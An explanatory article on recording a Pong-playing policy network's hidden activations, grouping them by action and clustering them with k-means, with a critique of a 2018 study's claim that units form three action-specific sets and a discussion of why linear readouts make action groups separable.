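# Clustering the hidden activations of a reinforcement-learning policy by the action taken

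## What is a policy network, and what is in its hidden layers?

A policy network is a neural network that takes in an observation and gives a score or probability for each available action. Policy networks are trained by reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, and some play video games very well. What they learn is stored in thousands or millions of numbers that training sets automatically. One way to study such a network is to stop its training, let it play, record the activity of its inner units at every moment, group the moments by the action taken, and run a clustering algorithm within each group. A 2018 study did this with the Atari game Pong, which is about the simplest game for seeing what such a recording contains.

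At each step, the learner, or *agent*, receives an *observation* (in Pong, an image of the screen) and responds with an *action*, such as moving the paddle up. The game then returns the next observation and a *reward*, a single number scoring what just happened. An *episode* is all the steps from the start of a match to its end. The *policy* is the rule for choosing actions based on observations. Often it gives a probability for each action, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over the steps that follow, usually giving later rewards less weight, so an action that brings no immediate reward can still be a good one.

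### Pong as a learning problem

In the version of the game that researchers now use, documented in Farama Foundation's *Pong*, the agent controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left. The screen is 210 by 160 pixels in colour, and there are six commands. Two are called "right" and "left", although the paddle moves up and down, because the old console had a wheel for games like this one. Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* describes both as turns of the wheel. The six commands are three wheel actions, each with or without the fire button, so the paddle has three actions: up, down and still. The study mentioned above, Phon-Amnuaisuk's *Learning to Play Pong using Policy Gradient Learning* (2018), uses the same three.

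The reward is +1 when the ball gets past the opponent, −1 when it gets past the agent, and 0 at every other step. An episode ends when one side has 21 points, so its thousands of steps include at most 41 nonzero rewards. Most of the difficulty of learning the game comes from how rare these rewards are.

In the current version, each step holds an action for four frames of the game. By default, the game also has a one-in-four chance on any frame of repeating the previous action, regardless of what the agent just selected. A list of the actions a network selected therefore only approximates what its paddle did.

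The small network in Phon-Amnuaisuk's study almost certainly derives from Karpathy's tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post of 31 May 2016. Phon-Amnuaisuk cites the post, and the input size, the hidden layer of 200 units and the treatment of the images all match. The tutorial used Pong as its running example, and its accompanying program became a template for others. The distributed-computing library Ray, for instance, offers a Pong example adapted from it "with minimal modifications".

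Karpathy's program cuts 35 rows off the top of the screen and 15 off the bottom, keeps every second pixel, and sets the background to 0 and the paddles and ball to 1, which gives an 80 by 80 grid. A single grid shows where the ball is but not which way it is going, so the program subtracts the previous grid from the current one. The ball appears in the difference as a patch of +1 where it is now and a patch of −1 where it was a step ago.

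A side effect is that anything that has not moved cancels out, including a paddle at rest. When the agent's own paddle is still, the input contains no information about its position. A plain network of this kind has no memory, so its hidden layers can't contain that information either.

### One frame through the network

Unrolling the difference frame gives a list, x, of 6,400 numbers. The network has 6,400 inputs, one hidden layer of 200 units and 3 outputs. "Hidden" means only that the layer lies between the input and the output.

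Every hidden unit has 6,400 *weights*, one for each pixel. It multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds up the products. If the sum is negative the unit outputs zero, and otherwise it outputs the sum. This cut-off at zero is the *ReLU*, short for rectified linear unit. With the weights of all 200 units collected in a matrix W₁, the whole layer is one equation:

h = ReLU(W₁x), where ReLU(s) = max(0, s)

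Suppose a unit has weight 0.3 at one pixel, −0.2 at the pixel beside it, and zero elsewhere. If the ball has just moved from the second pixel to the first, the input is +1 at the first and −1 at the second, and the sum is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. If the ball has moved the other way, the sum is −0.5 and the unit outputs zero. The unit is a crude motion detector with only two non-zero weights. Real units have thousands, so what they detect is rarely this simple.

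The list h of 200 outputs is the *activation vector* for that step. The output layer takes three weighted sums of it, with weights W₂, and these sums are the *action scores* z. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(a) = exp(z(a)) / [exp(z(up)) + exp(z(down)) + exp(z(still))], where z = W₂h

Scores of 2.0 for up, 0.5 for down and 0 for still, say, give probabilities of about 74%, 16% and 10%.

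Versions of the network differ in their outputs. Karpathy's original has a single output, the probability of moving up, and otherwise moves down, so it cannot keep still. Greydanus (2016) rewrote the program with three outputs and the softmax above. Phon-Amnuaisuk's network also has three outputs, but the published equation applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, to each score separately, so the three results need not add up to one. The choice between softmax and sigmoid doesn't change which action ranks highest, because both keep the scores in order.

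The three-output network has 1,280,000 weights in W₁, which turns pixels into activations, and only 600 in W₂, which turns activations into actions, so nearly everything the network has learned is in W₁.

An activation vector is also a point in space, with each unit's output as one coordinate. With two hidden units, the points could be plotted on paper. With 200 units they can't be, but distance is calculated the same way, as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two vectors' coordinates. Two steps lie close together if every unit has nearly the same output at both. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so all the points lie in the region where every coordinate is zero or more.

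An episode is a path through this space, with one point per step. Without memory, the activation vector depends only on the current difference frame, so two steps with the same difference frame land on the same point, whether they come from the same match or different ones. When nothing on the screen has moved, every input is zero, every unit outputs zero, and the point is at the origin, where softmax gives each action a probability of exactly one third.

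### Learning by policy gradient

At the start the weights are random and so is the play. Nobody supplies the right action for each frame. The method that Karpathy and Phon-Amnuaisuk use, *policy-gradient learning*, relies on what happened afterwards: the program plays an episode, and then makes the actions that preceded good results more probable and those that preceded bad results less so. For any weight w in the network and any step at which the agent took action a, the change is

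Δw = α × (R − b) × ∂ log p(a) / ∂w

The derivative at the end gives the direction to move w to make action a more probable the next time this input appears. The *learning rate* α is a small positive number that sets the size of the move. The *return* R is the sum of the rewards after the step, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor for each further step of delay. The *baseline* b is a typical return; Phon-Amnuaisuk uses the average for the episode. The update makes the action more probable if the return is above the baseline and less probable if it is below.

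The discount factor determines how much credit earlier actions get for a point. Phon-Amnuaisuk sets it to 0.9, so an action 20 steps before a point gets about 12% of that point's reward. With Karpathy's 0.99, it would get about 82%. The difference matters because the stroke that wins a point comes some time before the ball leaves the screen.

Williams (1992) introduced the rule, which predates both programs, under the name REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. Williams proved that, on average, its updates never point in a direction that lowers the expected reward. The proof covers immediate rewards, and Williams extends the method to rewards at the end of an episode under more limited conditions. In Williams's set-up, the network's evaluation is a single number, which every unit receives.

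It is worth following the rule down to one hidden unit, because the later questions about what units "do" depend on it. Take the weight from a given pixel to a given unit. If the unit's output was zero at that step, the weight does not change. If the unit was active, the change is the product of four things:

- the learning rate
- the return minus the baseline
- the value of the pixel
- a sum over the three actions of the unit's outgoing weight to each, multiplied by 1 − p for the action taken and by −p for the other two

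None of these terms refers to a ball, a paddle or a game situation, and none assigns the unit a role. A unit's incoming weights change according to its outgoing weights, which began as random numbers, and according to whether the play went well. The rule also doesn't require units to be easy to describe, or require one unit per action. If units in a trained network do have clear roles, those roles are a by-product of training the network to score points. The numbering of the units is also arbitrary, because swapping two of them together with all their weights leaves the network's play unchanged.

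### Convolutional and actor-critic networks

Most game-playing networks are more elaborate than this one, in two ways that matter when someone records their activations.

A *convolutional* network slides a small grid of weights across the image, instead of giving each unit its own weight for every pixel. Because the same weights apply everywhere, a pattern learned in one part of the image can be detected in any other. Phon-Amnuaisuk's version has 16 grids of 8 by 8, then 32 of 4 by 4, then an ordinary layer of 256 units that feeds the outputs. It learned much faster than a network with one ordinary hidden layer. With eight copies of the game running at once, its smoothed score reached 20 points ahead of the opponent at a stage of training where the other network was still 4 behind. As before, the outputs of the hidden units form an activation vector, here the 256 units of the last hidden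 layer and so 256 dimensions.

An *actor-critic* network has two outputs. The actor gives the action probabilities, and the critic gives the *value*, an estimate of the return from the present observation onwards. In Pong, the value should be low when the ball is about to slip past the agent's paddle and high when the opponent can no longer reach the ball. During training, the value replaces the baseline, so the rule compares each return with the estimate for that position instead of with an average over the episode. Training also reduces the squared difference between the value and the return.

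The action and value outputs are usually computed from the same hidden layer. Activations from two steps with the same best action can therefore lie far apart in that layer if the expected return is high at one step and low at the other. The plain Pong network has no value output, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

The agents in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) use a more recent design. Their input is a stack of four grey frames, which replaces the difference frame and keeps a resting paddle visible. An encoder turns the stack into 3,136 numbers. Its weights stay random in these experiments, which is not typical. Two ordinary layers follow, and then the network splits into a policy branch and a value branch. The training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), still makes rewarded actions more likely.

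### Why look inside at all

Older reinforcement-learning programs often didn't need this kind of inspection because they stored values in a table, with one entry for each state of the game or for each pair of state and action. Anyone could look up how the program rated a ball high on the left with the paddle low. This works only while the table is small. Phon-Amnuaisuk points out that an 80-by-80 screen whose pixels are either on or off has 2⁶⁴⁰⁰ possible states, a number with 1,927 digits. A network is the practical alternative to a table that large.

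Unlike a table, a policy network has no separate entries to read. A single weight in W₁ connects one pixel to one unit, contributes to the response to every frame in which that pixel changes, and affects the play only in combination with the other 1,280,599 weights. A unit's 6,400 weights can be drawn as a picture, and after training some of Phon-Amnuaisuk's pictures seem to show tracks of the ball. But a picture of one unit does not show which units are active together at a given moment, or how their combined activity affects the play.

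A policy network's weights can sometimes reveal something about what it has learned. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, printed the weights of a Pong policy as text and asked the language model Claude Opus 5.5 which Atari game the network had learned. The model answered correctly in all five attempts. The policy's input was the console's 128 bytes of memory, not pixels, and the model identified the game largely by finding the bytes with the largest weights and matching them to memory maps of the game that it could recall. It failed all five times on Ms. Pac-Man, where no map it recalled fitted. Identifying the game also falls far short of explaining what the 200 hidden activations represent at a particular step. The direct way to study those activations is to run the network and record them.

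## How are activations grouped and clustered, and what did this show in Pong?

Recording a policy network's activations and actions takes little extra work, because training programs already store most of what the analysis needs. Ray's Pong example appends the hidden layer's output to a list at every step for the later weight update. To study a trained network, the researcher turns off weight updates, so that the same input always produces the same activation vector, and lets the network play for N steps. The program saves the activation vector and the action at each step.

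The result is a table with N rows, one per step, and d columns, one per hidden unit. Each row is labeled with the action taken at that step. With 200 hidden units and 50,000 steps, the table contains ten million activations. The researcher groups the rows by action, runs k-means within each group, and looks at each cluster's centroid, which is the average of its activation vectors. With three actions and five clusters per action, this reduces the ten million activations to 15 centroids of 200 numbers each.

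Splitting the activations by action before clustering prevents clusters from mixing actions. Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, clustered without this split. Pravetz recorded 512 features per step from an agent playing Breakout, the Atari game of bat, ball and bricks, divided all the steps into 64 clusters, and trained a second policy that received only the number of the current cluster. The original agent scored 15.1 per life and the second policy scored 0.3, the same as random play. Pravetz's explanation is that k-means had grouped frames that had similar features but needed opposite actions, depending on how the ball was moving. Because splitting by action first guarantees that each cluster contains only one action, that property is not a finding.

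### How k-means works

k-means divides the rows of one action group into k clusters, C₁ to Cₖ, and tries to make this sum small:

J = Σⱼ Σ(i in Cⱼ) ‖hᵢ − μⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the activation vector at step i and μⱼ is the centroid of cluster j. J is the sum of the squared distances from each activation vector to the centroid of its cluster.

Checking every possible division would take far too long for a large table. The standard algorithm starts from k guesses for the centroids, often k rows picked at random, and alternates two operations:

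1. Assign each activation vector to the nearest centroid.
2. Move each centroid to the average of the vectors assigned to it.

Neither operation can increase J. The first assigns each row to its nearest center, and the second moves each center to the average of its rows, which is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them. There are only finitely many ways to divide the rows, so the grouping eventually stops changing and the algorithm ends. The final grouping depends on the starting point.

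### An example with four units

Suppose a network has four hidden units, and the recording contains four steps at which it moved the paddle up:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The average is (2.75, 2.75, 0, 0), with units 1 and 2 equally active. At every recorded step, however, one of the two was at least four times as active as the other. Even the nearest steps are 2.15 away from the average, and J for this single cluster is 25.5.

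With k now set to 2, we start with steps 1 and 2 as the centroids, which is a poor guess. Steps 3 and 4 are nearer to step 2, so the first cluster contains only step 1 and the second contains the other three steps, with an average of (2, 3.33, 0, 0). Step 2 is nearer to step 1 than to that average, so it moves to the first cluster. The new averages are (4.5, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 4.5, 0, 0), and no step changes cluster after that. J falls from 43 at the starting guess to 1.

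The algorithm fails from other starts, such as (3, 3, 0, 0) and (2.5, 2.5, 0, 0). It pairs step 1 with step 3 and step 2 with step 4, then stops immediately with J at 25. This groups the steps by their total activity, 6 or 5, and misses the pattern. Researchers therefore usually run k-means from several starts and keep the result with the lowest J. The choice of start can matter a lot on real recordings. In work on the board game Go, Pravetz ran k-means with three random seeds on the same recording, and the runs agreed poorly. They scored 0.214 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means identical clusters and 0 means chance agreement.

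The two centroids in the example represent two ways the network can arrive at the same action. If units 1 and 2 each have an outgoing weight of 1 to "up", the scores for up at the four steps are 6, 5, 6 and 5. You need the activation vectors to tell which unit produced each score. One centroid might be for a ball flying straight towards the top of the screen and the other for a ball about to bounce there, but the table contains no evidence for this.

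*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) shows that clustering can find separate routes of this kind in image and text classifiers when they exist. The researchers used training data that had been tampered with. In one case, the attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a sticker on them and labels them as speed limits. The trained network then classifies both these pictures and real speed limit signs as speed limits. Chen and colleagues recorded the last hidden layer's activations, split them by the network's output, and ran k-means with k = 2 on each group. More than 99% of the time, the tampered examples landed in a different cluster from the legitimate ones. This is the same procedure with labels in place of actions, and here the researchers knew in advance which examples had been tampered with. They also point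 out that k-means produces two clusters even for untouched labels, but those clusters were roughly equal in size.

In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) raise the same problem with averages. They record pairs of activation vectors and actions from a frozen policy and look for a typical example of each action. They reject the plain average because outliers distort it and it overlooks separate groups within one action. Instead, they train a small network to find a representative point for each action, then take the nearest recorded step. Using a recorded step avoids a blend that never occurred, but one example per action would still leave out one of the two routes in the table.

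### Clustering steps and clustering units

k-means on the rows of the table groups steps. The same algorithm can also run on the columns, and then it groups units, which answers a different question.

In the example, the columns are (5, 4, 1, 1) for unit 1, (1, 1, 5, 4) for unit 2, and (0, 0, 0, 0) for units 3 and 4. With k = 2, the best division puts units 1 and 2 in one cluster and units 3 and 4 in the other, giving J = 25. The next best, which isolates unit 1 or unit 2, gives J = 28.7. Clustering the rows separates the steps that use unit 1 from the steps that use unit 2, while clustering the columns groups units 1 and 2 together as the active ones. Both results correctly describe the same 16 numbers, but claims about kinds of situation require clustering the rows, and claims about kinds of unit require clustering the columns.

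To show that some units are "up units", the table would also need columns that cover all the action groups. Units 1 and 2 are active when the paddle moves up, but the table doesn't show whether they are just as active when it moves down.

Even with the full columns, there is no single correct way to group units. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) trained 270 small networks to read handwritten digits, kept the 249 that did so reasonably well, and clustered the units in each hidden layer. They used eight definitions of similarity, four based on how units respond to inputs and four on how units affect the output or the error. Definitions of the same type usually produced similar clusters, but clusters from the two types had little in common. The mismatch also appeared in 500 untrained networks, where it was slightly larger. Two units that respond to the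 same inputs can affect the network's output differently, so "units with the same function" is ambiguous, because "function" could mean either the response or the effect.

### Choices that change the result

The procedure leaves several decisions to the researcher, and some of them can change the clusters completely.

The action label can be the greedy action, meaning the most probable one, or an action drawn at random from the network's probabilities. Ray's program samples its actions. Suppose the network receives the same frame 100 times and gives probabilities of 74% for "up", 16% for "down" and 10% for "still". All 100 activation vectors are identical. With greedy labels, they all go in the "up" group. With sampled labels, they split about 74, 16 and 10, so the three groups overlap at the same point only because of the random draw. Greedy labels avoid this overlap, but the output layer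 computes them directly from the activation vectors, so some separation between the groups is unsurprising.

Greedy labels work poorly for frames in which nothing moves. In the plain Pong network, these frames all map to the origin and the three actions tie, so the program typically picks whichever action comes first in its list. If the recording contains many of these frames, they form a cluster at a single point within that action's group. The cluster would look like a very distinct internal state, although the network had no information.

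Console commands raise a similar problem. A network with one output for each of Pong's six commands gives six action groups, two each for moving the paddle up, moving it down and keeping it still. Merging each pair is sensible, but two clusters inside the merged "up" group may then correspond to "up" with and without the fire button. Two commands can also be equivalent in some situations but not in others. *No Prior Mask* (2023) describes a method that learns which commands have the same effect. In the shooting game Demon Attack, when the player can only move sideways and has no bullets, the only distinct effects are moving left, moving right and doing nothing. With bullets, the fire button would matter again. Phon-Amnuaisuk's network has only three outputs, so none need merging.

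Two networks that play identically can give different clusters, because k-means uses squared distance, which gives the most weight to the units that vary most. If unit 3 in the example had outputs of 0, 10, 0 and 10 instead of zeros, the best division into two clusters would pair step 1 with step 3 and step 2 with step 4. Dividing unit 3's incoming weights by 10 would shrink its output in proportion, because it is a ReLU unit, and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 would keep the action scores and the play the same. But unit 3's outputs would then be 0, 1, 0 and 1, and k-means would go back to the original pairs.

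One remedy is to normalise each unit before measuring distances, as *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022) does for image classifiers. But this can give rarely active units too much influence. If a unit fires equally strongly at three of 50,000 steps and is silent otherwise, dividing by its standard deviation puts those three steps about 129 standard deviations above the average, which can be enough to create a separate cluster. Either choice, normalising or not, favours some units over others. In Lange and colleagues' experiments on columns, normalising made little difference to which units were grouped together, but this is only weak evidence about k-means on rows, which is a different calculation. Chen and colleagues also compressed the activations to fewer dimensions before clustering, because distances in very high-dimensional spaces distinguish poorly between near and far points.

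Silent units, whose output is always zero, don't affect clusters of rows because they add nothing to the distance between steps. They do affect clusters of columns and any claim about "all" units. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, counts a unit as active if its average output exceeds 0.01. By this rule, Pong agents with an untrained encoder used only one to three of the 64 units in the next layer when the game had no random action repeats, while agents with a trained encoder used 58 to 64. Norton first took the number of active units as a sign of how complex a game is, but later withdrew that conclusion. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* reports that subtracting the average Pong screen from every input raised the number from 3–6 to 59–63. The way the image is prepared can therefore determine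 how many units there are to classify. A difference frame also removes the unchanging background, so Phon-Amnuaisuk's networks may have had fewer silent units, but the published analysis gives no count.

A network with one hidden layer has only that layer to cluster. In deeper networks, most researchers use the last hidden layer. Chen and colleagues found that using it alone gave better detection on handwritten digits than combining several layers, probably because early layers respond to simple features that only add noise. *Cluster Paths* (2025) instead clusters every layer separately and describes each input by the sequence of clusters it passes through. This keeps information about the earlier layers, but the number of possible paths grows quickly, reaching 125 with five clusters in each of three layers.

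Finally, k can't be chosen by minimising J alone, because the best achievable J never rises as k increases. In the example, it falls from 25.5 to 1, then 0.5, then 0, when every step is its own cluster. Chen and colleagues used k = 2 because they were looking for tampered and untampered data. *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making* (2026) uses k = 5 on recordings of people playing Atari games, because larger values produced clusters that nearly repeated each other, and reports a measure of how well separated the clusters are. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) sets k to the number of actions. *Graying the black box* (2016), a study of Atari networks, searched values of k from 15 to 25, on the grounds that smaller models were too simple and larger ones too cumbersome to analyse.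 These choices rest on convenience as much as evidence, although formal tests for the number of clusters exist.

### The 2018 study

Phon-Amnuaisuk applied the procedure to two networks with a single hidden layer, one with 200 units and one with 400. Once a network could beat the built-in opponent, Phon-Amnuaisuk froze its weights, ran it for 50,000 steps, and recorded the hidden activations and chosen action at each step. The paper doesn't state whether the actions were greedy or sampled.

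The published figure shows the activations as small images, in which each cell shows the strength of one unit's activation. The smaller network's 200 units are arranged in a 20 by 10 grid, and the larger network's 400 units in a 20 by 20 grid. Phon-Amnuaisuk ran k-means with k = 5 within each action group and plotted the results in three rows of five clusters, one row each for still, up and down.

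The main conclusion is that, after training, "all the hidden nodes converge into three sets", one for each action. Phon-Amnuaisuk calls this grouping "biologically sound" and likens it to how different areas of the brain have dedicated functions.

In a second analysis, Phon-Amnuaisuk draws the incoming weights of a hidden unit as an 80 by 80 picture of the game board. A bright pixel means that the unit's output rises when something appears at that place. The paper includes 72 of these pictures from randomly chosen units, eight from before training and 64 from after. The early ones have no obvious pattern, but many of the later ones contain streaks that Phon-Amnuaisuk interprets as the paths of the ball and the paddles.

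The streaks are evidence that training changed the weights in an organised way, and the eight early pictures provide a basic comparison. But almost any unit that learned anything should show some streaks, because under the policy-gradient rule, pixels that the ball and paddles often cross get many updates, while pixels they never reach keep their random starting weights. A weight picture therefore partly shows where things moved during training. To find out whether a unit responds most strongly to a particular trajectory, a researcher would have to show the network different trajectories and compare the unit's outputs.

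Phon-Amnuaisuk also compares these results with Hebbian learning, the idea that a connection between two nerve cells strengthens when both are active together. The comparison partly holds, because the policy-gradient rule also changes a weight only when both of its ends are active. But the direction of the change depends on the return and on the unit's outgoing weights, which are not part of Hebb's idea.

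### Do the units fall into three sets?

The analysis doesn't establish that each unit belongs to one action, mostly because Phon-Amnuaisuk ran k-means on activation vectors, the rows of the data, and didn't compare each unit's behaviour across actions. The clustering can show that the "up" group contains several different patterns of activity. Phon-Amnuaisuk, not the algorithm, created the three groups by splitting the recording according to the action the network took.

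The data Phon-Amnuaisuk had already recorded would be enough to check directly whether *all* units fall into three sets, one per action. Averaging each unit's activation separately over the up, down and still steps would give three numbers per unit, or 600 for the smaller network. If each average is classed as high or low, there are eight possible combinations, and only the three that are high for exactly one action fit the claim. A unit that is high for both up and down might respond to any approaching ball, and a unit that is high for all three actions, or for none, doesn't belong in any of the sets. The claim is strong because it rules out the other five combinations, and the study reports no numbers for it. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit's three outgoing weights would provide a second check, since they show which action scores the unit raises and lowers.

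Phon-Amnuaisuk's own account of the weights also fits badly with the claim. It describes the hidden units as a "dictionary" of basic patterns, from which the output layer builds each action by combining the active ones. A unit in such a dictionary can contribute to several actions, as units 1 and 2 in the example might. This description follows directly from how the network computes its scores and doesn't require three separate sets.

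The images can also mislead because a unit's place in the 20 by 10 grid depends on its number, which is arbitrary. If the program fills the grid row by row with ten units to a row, units 1 and 11 are neighbours and units 10 and 11 are at opposite edges. A bright patch therefore means only that units with certain numbers were active. This weakens the comparison with the brain, where an area is a physical place and distance affects which cells connect.

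Making a unit's position meaningful takes a special training method. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, gave every unit a coordinate, penalised weights in proportion to the length of the connection, and regularly swapped units within a layer when that shortened the strong connections. Their networks, which had two hidden layers of 32 units and moved an agent around a small grid, developed visibly separate parts for different directions of movement. Removing either the distance penalty or the swapping made the networks less modular. Phon-Amnuaisuk's training used neither, so there is no reason to expect units with related roles to be close together.

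The biological works that Phon-Amnuaisuk cites don't make up for the missing analysis of how hidden units interact. One is Fentress's 1976 book, *Simpler Networks and Behaviour*. The other's citation number is printed as a question mark, but it is probably the entry after Fentress in the reference list, a 1980 paper by Getting, Lennard and Hume on the nerve circuit that makes the sea slug *Tritonia* swim. According to its title, that paper identifies the cells and their synaptic interactions. Doing the same for a hidden unit would require tracing its connections and its effects on other units, which a picture of its activity doesn't show.

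The paper also lacks several ordinary controls. It doesn't score how selective each unit is, and it includes an untrained baseline for the weight pictures but not for the activations. Phon-Amnuaisuk doesn't report repeating the analysis on networks trained from other random starting weights, or switching off the supposed "up" units to see whether the paddle stops moving up. The paper gives no reason for choosing five clusters, and k-means set to find five would have returned five from almost any data.

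Methods for testing single units were already available. *How Do You Act?* (Meyes, Schneider and Meisen, 2020) studied networks that balance a pole on a cart or swing up a pendulum. It calculated the correlation between each hidden unit's activation and the network's output over an episode, and also ran ablations. The networks' actions are continuous, so the method would need some adaptation for Pong, but it examines each unit's activations over time, which a claim about units requires.

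It is also unclear how well the two Pong networks played. Phon-Amnuaisuk writes that the weights were frozen after the network had learned to beat the computer, but the paper's summary of scores covers neither the 200-unit nor the 400-unit network. It lists a plain network with 100 hidden units, whose smoothed score was still about −2 (equivalent to losing 21 to 19) after 24,000 episodes, and one with two hidden layers of 100 and 10 units, which had reached −6. Smoothed scores lag behind a network that is still improving, so these figures don't contradict the claim that the analysed networks could win. The learning curves for 200 and 400 units rise, and training took at least 40 hours for 20,000 episodes, which may explain why it stopped where it did. But the convolutional networks were the strongest players in the paper, and the analysis didn't include their activations. If the networks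 with 200 and 400 units played about as well as the one with 100, the clusters describe a mediocre player, and a better player's hidden layer might be organised differently.

The results support a more modest claim than the published one. Phon-Amnuaisuk showed that a researcher can sort a Pong network's activations by action and display several patterns within each action, and that training leaves visible structure in the input weights. The hypothesis that individual units specialise is reasonable, but the study didn't test it.

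### Later work

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the analysis on Pong. Several later studies share parts of the procedure, and two others, from 2016 and 2018, are independent relatives. They differ mainly in what they cluster and in whether they split the data first:

| Work | What goes into the clustering | Split first? | Number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Graying the black box* | A two-dimensional map of last-layer activations, plus the estimated value, for 120,000 Atari game states | No | 15 to 25 |
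| Phon-Amnuaisuk | Hidden activations in Pong, 200 or 400 per step | By action | 5 per action |
| Chen and colleagues | Last-layer activations of image and text classifiers | By the network's answer | 2 per answer |
| *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* | Estimates of how much each input feature contributed to the decision | No | Same as the number of actions |
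| Pravetz | Encoder features in Go and Breakout | No | 64 |
| *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making* | The probabilities that six models give to a human player's action | No | 5 |

Chen and colleagues' study is the closest match in method, but it involves no game or actions. Among the studies of game-playing agents, Pravetz's goes furthest in testing whether the clusters matter. On a small Go board, Pravetz replaced the current cluster number with a different one 2,500 times, and the chosen move changed in 69.4% of cases. However, these moves came from a new policy trained with only the cluster number as input. The result therefore shows that the clusters were useful to the new policy, but not that the original agent relied on the same divisions.

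## Why do activations separate by action?

Activations separate by action partly because of how the network computes its output. In most policy networks, the last hidden layer feeds a *linear readout*, an output layer that scores each action with a weighted sum of that layer's units, sometimes adding a constant (a *bias*) for each action. This readout divides the space of activation vectors into one region per action, even in an untrained network. Training can add to the separation by pulling activation vectors for the same action together and pushing those for different actions apart. Researchers have found this extra structure in image classifiers, in networks that imitate an expert, and in two reinforcement-learning tasks. One group did not find it in Pong, but their measurements for that game were incomplete.

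### The regions a linear readout creates

Write w_a for the outgoing weights to action a and c_a for its bias. Action a is the greedy action when its score is at least as high as every other score:

(w_a − w_b)·h + (c_a − c_b) ≥ 0 for every other action b

Each of these inequalities holds on one side of a flat boundary, and the region for action a is the set of points that satisfy all of them. With three actions, each region has at most two such boundaries.

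The region is *convex*, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Suppose two activation vectors both give "up" the highest score. At a point 30% of the way from the first to the second, every action's score is 70% of its score at the first plus 30% of its score at the second. "Up" scores highest at both ends, so it scores highest at this point too. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) give this proof, which they take from a standard textbook, in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*. Softmax doesn't affect the proof because it keeps the scores in the same order.

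Suppose a network has two hidden units, with outgoing weights (1, 0) for "up", (0, 1) for "down" and (0.6, 0.6) for "still", and no biases. "Up" has the highest score when unit 1 is more than 1.5 times as active as unit 2, "down" when unit 2 is more than 1.5 times as active as unit 1, and "still" in between. These three regions are wedges that meet at the origin. The plain Pong network has no biases either, so its regions in 200 dimensions are also wedges, and doubling every activation leaves the greedy action unchanged.

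If we label each step with the greedy action, the activations of a Pong network with random weights are exactly as separable as those of an expert player, so separability is not evidence of learning. In both networks, a linear classifier could predict the greedy action from the last hidden layer with 100% accuracy, because the output layer is already such a classifier.

Each action's region is convex, so it contains the average of any points inside it. Feeding the centroid of an action group, or of any cluster within that group, into the output layer therefore always produces the group's action. The centroid gives the "right" action even when it is a blended activation that never occurred in play, which Vamshi and Yang warn about.

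The readout also discards most of what the hidden layer contains. With three actions, the probabilities depend only on two differences between scores, so an activation vector in a layer of 200 units can move in 198 independent directions without changing the probabilities. k-means uses distance in all 200, so most of the variation it measures may have no bearing on the action. This is one way that clustering without first splitting by action can mix actions, as it did in Pravetz's Breakout experiment.

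### Where the guarantee stops

The argument applies only to the action the network ranks highest, which may not be the best one. Tětková and colleagues make the same distinction between a classifier's predictions and the true labels. If the groups still separated cleanly when every Pong frame was labelled with the best action, that would show skill, but nobody has such labels.

The guarantee also doesn't cover sampled actions, because a policy can sample different actions from identical activation vectors, which no boundary can separate. Training usually makes a policy more confident, so sampled actions match greedy ones more often. The groups can then look better separated after training even if the activation vectors are no more tightly clustered. Phon-Amnuaisuk doesn't state whether the 2018 study labeled activations with sampled or greedy actions, so it is unclear whether its action groups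 had to be separable.

Earlier layers carry no guarantee, because the rest of the network can bend the boundaries. To measure how much, Tětková and colleagues took pairs of inputs that a network put in the same class, marked ten evenly spaced points on the line between their activation vectors, fed those points through the remaining layers, and counted how many came out in the same class. In a network that sorts wrist-sensor recordings into four kinds of physical activity, about 80% did at the first layer they examined and 100% at the last. According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), two layers are enough for a class to consist of separate pieces in the input space.

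The plain Pong network has only one hidden layer, so the guarantee applies to that layer. In an actor-critic network whose policy branch has its own hidden layer, the guarantee applies there and not in the layer that the policy and value branches share.

### Separable groups need not be clusters

Two groups of steps are separable if a flat boundary can divide their activations. They can be separable without being clusters in the ordinary sense, which would require steps in the same group to lie closer to each other than to steps in the other group.

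Suppose the two-unit network has activations (3, 1.9), (3, 2.1) and (12, 1) at three steps. At the first, "up" scores 3 and "still" scores 2.94, so the paddle moves up. At the second, "up" scores 3 and "still" scores 3.06, so the paddle stays still. At the third, "up" scores much higher than "still", so the paddle moves up. The first and third steps belong to the same action group, although their activations are about 9 apart. The first two are only 0.2 apart, so k-means with k = 2 would put them in the same cluster even though their actions differ.

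A common measure of clustering compares the variation inside two groups with the distance between them:

V(a, b) = (σ_a² + σ_b²) / (2‖μ_a − μ_b‖²)

Here μ_a is the centroid of group a and σ_a² is the average squared distance of its members from that centroid. If both groups have σ² = 1 and their centroids are 10 apart, V is 0.01, and the groups are tight and well separated. If the centroids are 1 apart, V is 1. Perfectly separable groups can have a V of any size, because their points can spread any distance along the boundary.

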